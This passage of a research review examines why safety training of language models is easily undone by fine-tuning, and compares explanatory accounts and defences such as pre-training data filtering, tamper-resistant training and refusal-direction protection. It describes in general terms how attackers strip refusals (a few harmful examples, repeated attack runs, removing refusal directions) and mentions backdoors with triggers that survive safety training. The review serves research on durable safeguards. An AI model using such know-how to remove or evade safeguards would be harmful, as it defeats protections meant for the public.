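The four explanations mostly concern different things, and all four could be true of the same model. Elasticity concerns how much data a model has seen, the shallow-alignment account concerns positions in an answer, the low-rank account concerns the model's internals, and ordinary fine-tuning dynamics concern the updates. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites the first three in one paragraph as evidence that safety training is shallow. Other work combines two of the four. For example, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* treats large gradients as the trigger for an elastic return to pre-training, and Labunets traces the refusal direction to the word that refusals begin with.

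Elasticity predicts that further training will move a model back toward its base model in particular, whereas ordinary dynamics predict that it will move in whatever direction the new data favor. If the shallow-alignment account is right, refusals that reach further into an answer should last longer, but the low-rank account predicts no such benefit if the same few directions produce refusals at every position. The low-rank account also conflicts with ordinary dynamics about the effect of harmless data, because an update unrelated to safety should nearly always miss a few directions among billions. The shallow-alignment account and ordinary dynamics hardly conflict, since ordinary dynamics also put the largest early updates on the opening tokens.

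### The predictions side by side

In the table, "loss" means later fine-tuning removes the trained behaviour, and "faster" means the removal takes fewer examples. Researchers have stated only some of the table's predictions. The rest are inferences from each account's premises.

| Test | Elasticity | Shallow alignment | Low-rank structure | Ordinary dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety data of the same kind | Faster loss | No change | No change | No change, or slower loss |
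| More varied safety data | Silent | No change unless refusals also reach deeper | Slower loss if refusal spreads over more directions | Slower loss |
| A larger model | Faster loss | Silent | Silent | Harmful data act faster, harmless data do less damage |
| More pre-training | Faster loss | Silent | Silent | Faster loss, including of pre-trained abilities |
| First tokens held fixed | Silent | Refusals survive | Silent | Refusals survive, because the largest updates fall there |
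| Behaviour with no refusal opening, such as sentiment | Fast reversal | Silent | Silent | Fast reversal |
| Trained-in misbehaviour, then reversed | Fast return to the base model | Silent | Silent | Fast if the new data oppose it |
| Traces left after reversal | Few, and no larger after longer training | Some, later in the answer | Silent | More after longer training |
| Unrelated harmless data | Loss | Loss if the answers open in an unfamiliar way | Little loss | Depends on the training settings |

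The three "faster loss" entries for elasticity come from the experiments of Ji and colleagues, and their theorem does not imply any of them. Let N₁, N₂ and n be the amounts of pre-training, safety and new data. In the pooled model behind the theorem, the new data lengthen the code for the safety data by about

n/(N₁ + N₂) × (1 − A),

where A measures how far the new data and the safety data favour the same responses, and is zero when they are opposed. Ten times as much safety data barely changes this, because N₁ is so much larger than N₂. Doubling the pre-training data roughly halves it. With opposed data, the loss per unit of new data is 0.091 when there is ten times as much pre-training data as safety data, and 0.048 when there is twenty times as much. What grows with pre-training is only the ratio between the change for the safety data and the change for the pre-training data. Model size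 sets the depth of the token tree and drops out of that ratio altogether. So if larger or longer-trained models do lose their refusals faster, the compression argument isn't the reason.

### What existing results already settle

Ji and colleagues saw sentiment training on film reviews rebound in much the same way as refusal training, even though film reviews have no standard opening like that of refusals. Training can therefore reverse quickly without a set opening. This doesn't refute the shallow-alignment account of refusals, but it means that account is less needed to explain why refusal training reverses quickly.

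The evidence from trained-in misbehaviour is more mixed. Huang and colleagues reversed broad misbehaviour within a few updates, as both elasticity and ordinary dynamics predict. But *Beyond Safe Data* also cites experiments in which planted behaviours, set off by a particular trigger, survived several kinds of safety training. If models had a general pull towards pre-training, these behaviours should have faded too. Ordinary dynamics explain their survival more easily, because training without the trigger puts little pressure on the behaviour it sets off.

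The traces that Huang and colleagues found after reversal grew with the length of the earlier training. A simple return to the base model can't explain this, so the result distinguishes between the two accounts more directly.

The evidence on more safety data is inconsistent. Ji and colleagues found that models trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster, whereas Huang and colleagues found that the length of safety training made no visible difference. The two tests are not quite the same, since Ji and colleagues varied the number of different examples and Huang and colleagues varied the number of updates on a fixed set of 8,192 examples.

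Holding the first tokens fixed protects refusals well, as the shallow-alignment account predicts, but other constraints also work. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a method that selects a small set of safety-related tokens by meaning rather than position. At each step of an answer, it keeps the model's confidence in those tokens close to that of a safety-aligned reference model and leaves the other tokens largely free. This also prevents much of the loss of refusals. Asif and Amiri got a similar benefit by holding refusal directions in place inside the model. They found the worst damage in the middle and later layers.

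These results are of limited use for choosing between the accounts. Suppose an update shifts a refusal direction, which makes refusal words less likely and so changes the opening of the answer. Blocking any one of these steps would preserve the refusal. A successful defence therefore shows that what it protects is involved in the damage, but not that the weakness originates there.

For unrelated harmless data, training settings have a large effect, as the earlier comparison of runs with and without warm-up showed. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found the same for a wider range of abilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools and tested what happened to nine older abilities, including refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to trick it. Two settings differed by only 1.03 percentage points on the new task, but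 the one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same general pattern.

Most of the forgetting was in tasks where the model has to write something. Scores fell on coding, mathematics, instruction following and the two safety tests, but held up fairly well on multiple-choice tests. So if a study finds that refusals fade faster than multiple-choice knowledge, the difference may come from the kind of test rather than from anything specific to safety.

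### Whether larger models lose refusals faster

The claim that rebound grows with model size rests on three Qwen models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide the best independent check in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples. Most were harmless passages from books, and up to 2% (100 examples) were compliant answers to harmful requests. After each of five passes over the data, a separate model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to new harmful requests from 0 to 1. The team then subtracted the score the tested model had received before fine-tuning.

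Larger models picked up more harmful behaviour. After five passes, the gain in score rose by 0.063 (standard error 0.020) for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If this is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more. The slope was already 0.037 after the first pass.

Elasticity predicts this, but we would also expect it if larger models learn more from each example, a possibility that Bowen and colleagues raise themselves. They also trained the same models on slanted political commentary, which teaches a bias but has little to do with refusals. Larger models learned this faster too, with a slope of 0.040 and a standard error of 0.017. The two slopes differ by 0.023, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.026 if the estimates are independent. The scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no clear sign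 that size matters more when training undoes safety than when it teaches something new.

The scoring may exaggerate the trend too. The judge gave higher scores to specific, convincing answers, and larger models write better answers. A larger model could therefore score higher than a smaller one even if both lost their refusals at the same speed.

The trend reversed in one family, Gemma 2, where larger models were less susceptible than smaller ones. The team estimated a probability of at least 92% that this reversal was real for the harmful data. It may reflect how Google trained these models, or the smallest one may be unusually easy to corrupt. Either way, size alone does not determine how fast refusals disappear.

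Most other studies of model size don't measure how quickly an attack undoes safety training. Under one attack, Hossain and colleagues got somewhat higher harmfulness scores from their two largest models than from the 8-billion-parameter versions. Under a second attack, which they tried on one of the two model families, size made almost no difference. But they searched for the most damaging settings each time, so the scores measure how harmful an attacker can make a model.

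*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without their safeguards, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap in dangerous capability widens with size. But it calculates dangerous capability by multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy on a test of relevant knowledge. If removing the safeguards raises compliance from 0% to 90% in two models with 40% and 80% accuracy, the gaps are 0.36 and 0.72. The second model is more dangerous because it is more accurate, even though its refusals were no easier to remove.

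Harmless fine-tuning should be a better test for separating elasticity from ordinary dynamics, because elasticity predicts more damage in larger models, while ordinary dynamics predict less if forgetting follows an earlier scaling law cited in *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025). In that law, forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data and shrinks as the model gets larger. However, the law describes how well a model still predicts its pre-training text, so it may not apply to refusals.

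The data so far support neither prediction. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports harmfulness scores after one training pass over Dolly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.30, and Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.20 and 0.22. Only the Qwen models belong to the same family, and the difference between them is within the reported error. All three runs also used the same learning rate, which may suit one size better than another.

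Larger models might have some protection that none of the four accounts covers. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes an attempt to stop models from refusing politically sensitive requests by changing their activations. An 80-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its refusals of harmful requests, while in two 4-billion-parameter models the refusal rate fell to 78% and 55%. The researchers suggest that the larger model keeps different kinds of refusal apart. If so, fine-tuning that disturbs one kind might not affect the others. However, the experiment didn't involve fine-tuning, and the larger model also had a different architecture.

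Larger models probably learn harmful behaviour from fewer examples, with exceptions. This matches the pattern Ji and colleagues reported, but the independent evidence doesn't link it to a pull towards pre-training.

### Whether more pre-training makes refusals more fragile

There is even less evidence on the effect of more pre-training. Ji and colleagues found faster rebound in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a single small model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) suggests another possible reason. As pre-training goes on, a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights, so a change of the same size does more damage. Refusals could then disappear faster even if nothing pulls the model back towards an earlier state.

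That finding is also hard to reconcile with elasticity. These models lost abilities they had gained in pre-training, and if the spring analogy holds, more pre-training should have made those abilities harder to disturb.

The content of pre-training may matter more than the amount. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared ordinary models with models whose pre-training included safety material. All of them had low attack success rates after safety training. Fine-tuning on school mathematics then nearly quadrupled the rate in the ordinary models but raised it only slightly in the others. Elasticity can explain this, since a model that reverts towards its pre-training behaviour will stay safer if that behaviour was already safe. But the earlier exposure could also have made refusals harder to undo from the start, so this result doesn't favour one account over another.

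*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also provides some evidence against the idea that relative data volume decides the outcome. It reports that the number of harmful examples needed to corrupt a model depends very little on the amount of clean data.

### An experiment that could decide

The studies so far have mostly changed one property of the safety data at a time, and often changed others by accident. A better experiment would cross three of them. It would start from one base model with only light instruction training and produce eight safety-trained versions, one for each combination of:

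- 1,000 or 10,000 different harmful requests
- refusals only at the start of an answer, or also up to 100 tokens into a harmful one
- one standard refusal opening or sixteen, with the rest of the refusal unchanged

All eight versions should use the same training method, because mixing methods would make the results very hard to interpret. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, training on written reasoning and a form of preference training, and found that the method affects how a model computes refusals internally.

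The training data should also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, because training only on refusals could teach a model to refuse everything. Such a model would get a perfect safety score, so when Wang and colleagues used refusals as training targets in a control experiment, their safety measures could not distinguish preserved judgement from a general collapse into refusal. They also compared 1,000 different answers with sets of only 1 and 154 different refusals, which mixed up the effect of variety with the effect of refusing. Testing every version on harmless requests that sound dangerous would reveal a collapse into refusal, and the crossed design separates the two effects.

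Equal starting safety is harder to arrange. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on narrower data levelled off at lower safety rates. Large differences in safety are also hard to see when refusal rates are close to 100%. Two models that refuse 99% and 99.99% of the time look almost the same on 300 requests, but their log-odds of refusing are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second may take much more training to change. Matching the average log-odds would be better, at a level that all eight versions can reach, perhaps the equivalent of a 90% refusal rate.

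The versions with 10,000 requests would need a lower learning rate so that they reach this level only at the end of their data. That introduces a new difference, so the experiment needs a control that makes ten passes over the 1,000 requests at the same lower rate. If this control behaves like the versions with 10,000 requests, what matters is the number of updates rather than the number of different examples.

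Each version would then go through the same fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples and, separately, on one harmless dataset. The harmless runs should use two settings that teach the task equally well, one gentle and one rough, because Joshi and colleagues found that settings alone can produce a large difference. The main measurement would be the number of examples needed to halve the refusal rate, both at the start of an answer and after 50 tokens of a harmful one. Training on harmful examples should also continue well past the point where the model behaves like its base version. Ji and colleagues saw the decline slow and level off, which they attribute to the model being close to its pre-trained distribution. Training for longer and measuring the distance from the base model throughout would show whether models settle there.

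Another comparison would test whether safety training is unusually easy to undo. During safety training, the researchers could also teach every version of the model an unrelated writing skill that the base model lacks, such as an invented report format, until the model's tendency to use it is as strong as its tendency to refuse.

| Account | Expected result | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Versions with more safety data lose refusals faster, and the change slows near the base model | The amount of data makes no difference, and models pass the base model without slowing |
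| Shallow alignment | Versions with deeper refusals last longer, whatever the amount or variety | Deeper refusals resist a supplied harmful opening but disappear just as fast under fine-tuning |
| Low-rank structure | Versions with varied openings spread refusal over more directions and last longer | Refusal spreads over more directions but disappears just as fast |
| Ordinary dynamics | Rough settings do most of the harmless damage, and refusals fade about as fast as the new skill | Refusals fade much faster than the new skill, even with gentle settings |

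These results would refute each account as an explanation of why refusals are so easy to remove, but the account could still accurately describe what safety training does. For example, safety training could still change mainly the first few tokens of a response even if deeper refusals turned out to be no more durable.

Combinations of the three properties could also be informative. If depth helps only when the openings also vary, the shallow-alignment and low-rank accounts are each partly right. If varying the openings helps against harmful examples but not harmless data, the two kinds of damage probably need separate explanations.

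The test set would have to be fairly large. With 300 requests and refusal rates near 50%, two versions must differ by about 8 percentage points before the gap exceeds twice its standard error. With 1,000 requests, a gap of about 4.5 points is enough. The comparison would also need several random seeds, since some of the effects reported so far are only a few points.

Repeating the experiment on three or more sizes from one model family would also test elasticity's claim about scale, by comparing how fast refusals disappear with how fast the same model learns a harmless new behaviour. If larger models do both faster by the same factor, they are just better learners. The results would support elasticity only if refusals disappeared disproportionately fast as models grew. Bowen and colleagues proposed nearly the same comparison in 2024.

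## Training methods meant to make safety last

Each explanation of why refusals disappear suggests a remedy. If models drift back towards what they learned in pre-training, developers should change the pre-training data. If refusals depend on too few tokens or directions, developers should spread them across more, or protect the directions they depend on. If fine-tuning overwrites any behaviour that conflicts with the new data, developers could simulate the attack and train the model to withstand it. The clearest success so far has come from keeping dangerous knowledge out of pre-training, which is a different goal from making refusals last. Methods with that second goal have mostly failed against determined attackers.

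### Filtering the pre-training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that never learned dangerous information would be harder to misuse than one trained to suppress it. They measured knowledge of weapons-related biology with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about expert topics that stand in for hazardous information.

Their filter first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed this check, and the strict version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version added a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

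The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. On a version of WMDP-Bio in which a model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after pre-training. By comparison, ten harmful examples of 300 tokens each, or 3,000 tokens in total, are enough to undo much of a chat model's safety training.

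Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics either. But it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on such topics. This fits elasticity, because only the circuit-broken model could return to a pre-trained state that contained the knowledge. A simpler explanation is that circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and blocks access to it, so any training that disturbs the block can make the knowledge usable again.

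### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

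The team also added documents with false biology to the training data, expecting this to make the real facts harder to learn. The false documents gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, estimates its cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the training text, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. If so, the protection will last only while good text on the subject is hard to collect.

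The models were also small and had no instruction training. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test. The experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning a much larger filtered model would withstand.

### Filtering out harmful behaviour

Developers could also shape a model's behaviour during pre-training. *Safety Pretraining*, the 2025 project described earlier, included safety material in pre-training, and its models kept most of their refusals after fine-tuning on school mathematics. But when O'Brien and colleagues deliberately attacked filtered models from the same project, they found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. A prompt with a few examples of the unwanted behaviour could also elicit it.

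O'Brien's team suggests that this is because models acquire knowledge and behaviour from pre-training in different ways. A particular scientific fact appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them, whereas a willingness to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such precise information. Removing harmful text may even backfire. In two earlier studies, researchers found that models trained without it were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts, and speculated that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

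These results are hard to reconcile with elasticity. If models return to their pre-training distribution, removing harmful behaviour from that distribution should protect them against deliberate attacks as well as harmless fine-tuning. A plausible explanation consistent with elasticity is that even filtered text is full of questions followed by helpful answers, so a model returning to it would still tend to comply. In that case, filtering out harmful text would not remove the behaviour an attacker wants.

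### The order of pre-training data

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the order of pre-training data affects later safety training. The experiments used very small models and artificial tasks, which let the researchers control exactly what each model was trained on.

In one experiment, models had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, inferring which from a few examples. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training. Others began with 90% of their training examples from one task and moved gradually to an even mix. Researchers then trained each model to refuse one task but not the other. The models that started with the uneven mix rarely refused the wrong task, while those trained on an even mix throughout often did so early in refusal training.

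The uneven start had led the models to handle the two tasks in separate parts of the network. Disabling one component in these models reduced accuracy to 2% on one task and left it at 99% on the other. In the evenly trained models, disabling the same component reduced accuracy on the two tasks to 52% and 43%. The comparison includes only 22 of the 100 evenly trained models, because the rest did not learn both tasks well enough. All 100 models with the uneven start were included.

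A second experiment used an invented language with rules about which facts could appear together, such as a rule that anyone called Bob is a builder. One group of models was pre-trained on text in which a constant 40% of sentences broke the rules. For the other group, the share rose from 5% to 80% during pre-training, averaging about 42%. After fine-tuning on correct sentences alone, both groups almost always wrote correct sentences when generating freely. But on prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the group with the rising share gave rule-breaking answers less probability than the other group did, even though its pre-training had ended with mostly rule-breaking text.

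The pooled model behind the elasticity theorem cannot explain this result because it depends only on the amount of each kind of training data. In a real model, early data may shape the structure that later training modifies.

Bruijns and colleagues did not test whether later fine-tuning undoes the rules, so it is unclear whether such an ordering would make safety last longer. The models that followed the rules more reliably also relied more heavily on attention in their first layer, and blocking one connection there made them break the rules more often. Separating safe from unsafe behaviour may make safety training more precise but also make safety easier to remove. Bruijns and colleagues also say they do not know how far the findings apply to large models.

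### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR), the best-known attempt to build tamper resistance after pre-training. TAR simulates many short attacks while training the model to remain safe after an attack.

The process starts with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this is a method that pushes the model's activations on the topic towards random values. For refusals, it is standard safety training. The developers then repeat four steps:

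1. Copy the current model and attack the copy, usually with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would have made it safer, and average this over several simulated attacks.
4. Apply that change to the original model, together with another change that preserves its general abilities.

If θ stands for the original model's weights, the whole objective is to minimise

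λ₁ × E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

E is the average over simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. L_retain combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text from their values after the first safeguard.

TAR treats a fine-tuning attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it doesn't have to trace each original weight's influence through every step of the attack. Suppose a model has a single weight of 5 and an attack lowers it to 2. TAR finds the direction in which the safety loss falls at 2, then moves the original weight from 5 in that direction. This ignores that a different starting weight would also have changed the shift.

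Results depend heavily on the choice of safety loss. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy after the attack, which means spreading probability evenly over possible tokens. This worked better than making the correct next token as unlikely as possible. That loss has no limit, since −log p keeps growing as p approaches zero, and training can become unstable. The model also learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. Entropy does have a limit (with two tokens, it cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69), and rewarding it eventually kept the simulated attacker's loss high throughout the attack. For refusals, they used the DPO loss, which rewards the attacked model for preferring refusals to harmful answers.

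They tested the knowledge version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, using up to 26 attacks, most of which lasted 500 steps. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge from a trained model. It shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, average | RMU after attacks, average | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
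|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

In its developers' own tests, the version of TAR meant to preserve refusals was much less effective than the version meant to suppress knowledge. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary safety training. (The accompanying text gives 61.7% for TAR.) TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

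### Independent tests of durability

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined the biology version of TAR. The TAR team originally claimed that the method could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but changed this to hundreds in a later revision of its paper. Qi's team repeated three of the original attacks, each lasting 1,000 steps, five times with different random seeds. The originally published results fell within the range of the new ones, but the most successful run of each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy, close to the level of the undefended model.

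An average over attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result. If each run has a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent runs is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

The team found the same problem with representation noising, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a defended Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the repeated tests, the worst run at two of the training settings left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

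TAR also did more damage than its developers' tests had shown.

| Test | Llama 3 8B chat model | Same model with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often wrote nonsense, even in reply to simple questions about biology. Training it to hide one kind of knowledge had also weakened its refusals, so it answered more harmful requests on other topics than it had before.

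In some of the attacks on TAR, the training loss jumped during the first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that very large gradients were damaging the model. If so, part of TAR's apparent resistance came from making the attacker's training unstable. This can make an attack harder, but the knowledge remains in the model, and an attacker can still recover it if training stays stable.

TamperBench, the 2026 comparison of attacks, confirmed that the problem extends well beyond TAR. Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of a Llama 3 chat model, all released by other teams. TAR lowered the harmfulness score under the most damaging attack from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut accuracy on a knowledge test from about 45% to 18%. The other defences did little against deliberate attacks, including ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing even when its refusal direction is removed.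 ReFAT should have helped if fine-tuning worked mainly by weakening that direction.

The team also applied seven published defences to each of three models. Four left the average harmfulness of the attacked chat models within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others reduced the Llama models' accuracy on the knowledge test to 7–9% without preventing most of the harm. TAR, the seventh, lowered one model's average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

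Some defences worked better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, every version tuned this way still scored at least 0.82. These methods may therefore help when a little harmful data gets into an otherwise ordinary dataset, but they don't stop someone who is trying to remove the refusals.

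Hossain's team did not test pre-training filters, so its results don't conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues. Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that people running their own copy of a model can often use prompts or change its internal activations instead, which takes far fewer resources.

### Guarding and repairing refusal directions

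Other remedies follow more directly from the structural accounts. Recovery examples and limits on the first few tokens target shallow alignment. Varied refusal openings are meant to spread refusal over more directions, and Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard defence protects the refusal directions a model already has.

The method leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small edits to the activations. It penalizes the part of each edit that lies along those directions but doesn't penalize edits at right angles to them, so the model can still learn a new task.

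When Gemma and Llama models were trained on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded 68% to 75% of the time with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 1% to 3% of the time with RefusalGuard. However, the RefusalGuard models scored lower on useful tasks. For example, the Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA.

However, 21% to 35% of answers still received the highest harmfulness rating with RefusalGuard, which is hard to reconcile with attack success rates of 1% to 3%. The reported attack success rate is almost exactly the share of answers that were not refusals. Some answers may have contained both a refusal and harmful content, which would mean that the method preserved the appearance of refusal better than it preserved safety.

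RefusalGuard works only if the developer controls the fine-tuning. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to repair a model after fine-tuning, with no further training. They take the refusal direction from the original chat model and change the fine-tuned model's weights so that harmful requests produce more activation along that direction.

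In a preliminary test on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data, a simpler version of the method cut the success rate of an automated prompt attack from 31% to 4%. Using the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction in the same layer lowered the rate only to 25%. The fine-tuned model still refused every plain harmful request before the repair, so the test mostly measured resistance to manipulative prompts.

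The repair can only amplify activation that is already present along the refusal direction. Its success therefore suggests that harmless fine-tuning left part of the original refusal mechanism in place, as we would expect from the low-rank account. This result does not show that the mechanism would survive a deliberate attack.

### Why missing knowledge lasts longer than a refusal

A model that refuses a request may still know the answer. An attacker then only has to change whether it answers, and that decision works in much the same way for many different requests. If the model doesn't know the answers, it has to learn each missing fact separately. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four equally likely answers each. A model that knows none of the answers needs 2 bits of information per question, or 2,000 bits in total. A model that knows them all but refuses to give them needs only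 one bit, to switch from refusing to answering.

The low-rank account explains the refusal half of this contrast well, because a few shared directions would let one change affect many answers. Ordinary fine-tuning dynamics explain the other half, since a small dataset can easily change how a model uses information it already has but cannot add facts that the dataset does not contain.

The advantage seems to come from the model never learning the facts, because knowledge that developers suppress after pre-training returns much more easily. In tests by Qi and colleagues, accuracy on dangerous biology largely recovered even when the model was fine-tuned on text from the set that TAR was supposed to leave unaffected. That text was not meant to teach the suppressed facts, so most of them were probably still in the model.

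The success of filtering is therefore only weak evidence for elasticity. Elasticity predicts that a filtered model will be hard to corrupt, but so does any explanation in which fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model already has. Filtering out harmful behaviour did not give similar protection, which fits the second explanation better.

An experiment with two models could test whether elasticity or the simpler explanation accounts for the effect of filtering. Researchers would pre-train both models on the same dangerous documents but give one twice as much other text. Once both had the same knowledge of the subject, the researchers would suppress it in the same way and count the harmless examples needed to restore it. The counts should differ if the relative amount of pre-training data matters, and should be about the same if it matters only that the knowledge is still there.

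## What follows for models with public weights

Most of the remedies that work require someone other than the attacker to control the fine-tuning. A company keeps that control if it sells fine-tuning as a service, but permanently loses it if it publishes the weights. The safest assumption about an open-weight model is that anyone who wants to remove its refusals can do so. The risk of releasing it then depends on what it can do without them, which is harder to test than whether it refuses. OpenAI tested this before releasing an open model in 2025, but many published evaluations still leave the refusals in place.

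### Who controls the fine-tuning

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, they supply the examples and the company runs the training. The company can choose gentle training settings, add safety examples, or limit how much the first few output tokens may change. It can test the result before anyone uses it. Because the model stays on the company's computers, the company can also filter requests and answers, and shut the model down. Someone who downloads the weights makes all these choices alone and can ignore a recommended loss function.

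Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards by how much control they require over where a model runs. The effects of data filtering and refusal training are part of the weights, so they are released with the model. Content filters require control of the model's inputs and outputs, and bans on malicious users require control of access, so a developer loses both when the weights are published. People with the weights can also do things that customers of a hosted service can't, such as deleting a refusal direction.

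Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights does not guarantee safety if customers can fine-tune it. *Illusory Safety* (2025) describes the safeguards of three such closed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, as easy to remove. Screening the fine-tuning data is a weak defence by itself, since the ten persona conversations used in 2023 passed OpenAI's moderation tool, yet training on them removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Testing the fine-tuned model should catch more, although plain test requests could miss harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

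| Remedy | Hosted fine-tuning | Well-meaning user of public weights | Attacker with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on changes to the first tokens | Company can impose it | Helps if the user adopts it | Attacker leaves it out |
| Gentle settings, added safety examples | Company can impose them | Help if the user adopts them | Attacker leaves them out |
| Retesting and content filters | Company can require them | Help if the user adopts them | Attacker leaves them out |
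| Deeper or more varied refusals | Some protection | Some protection, mainly against accidents | Somewhat more work at best |
| Tamper-resistant training | Possible extra layer | May make the model less useful | Mostly fails against repeated attacks |
| Dangerous knowledge filtered out of pre-training | Protects | Protects | Protects until the attacker supplies the knowledge |

The column for well-meaning users deserves more attention than it usually gets. Someone might adapt an open model for customer service, weaken its refusals without noticing, and then publish it or offer it to the public. Dombrowski and colleagues include this case in their tests. A developer could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing suitable training settings and a short safety test along with the weights, though neither would hinder an attacker.

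### What each explanation adds

Ji and colleagues argue that open-sourcing a model lets outside experts find and fix weaknesses quickly but also makes misuse easier. They warn that if better methods of inverse alignment become feasible, stripping a model's safeguards will take much less effort, and this will upset the balance between attack and defence.

This warning depends only on safety training being fragile. An attacker wants the refusals gone, whether or not the model also drifts towards its pre-training distribution. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues had already removed the refusals of the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200, so even a free method would save an attacker very little. Attackers now gain much more from improvements in the models themselves.

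Elasticity would matter for policy if refusals became more fragile as models grew and trained on more data, because each generation would be harder to protect than the last. The evidence for that is thin. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the remedy Ji and colleagues hope for, a more robust alignment algorithm. If the relative volume of data causes the problem, an algorithm that leaves the volumes unchanged shouldn't help much. They also mention cleaning the pre-training data, which they consider effective but not cost-effective. This looks too pessimistic for a single dangerous subject, since the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues took less than 1% of the training computation, although removing every kind of undesirable behaviour would take far more work.

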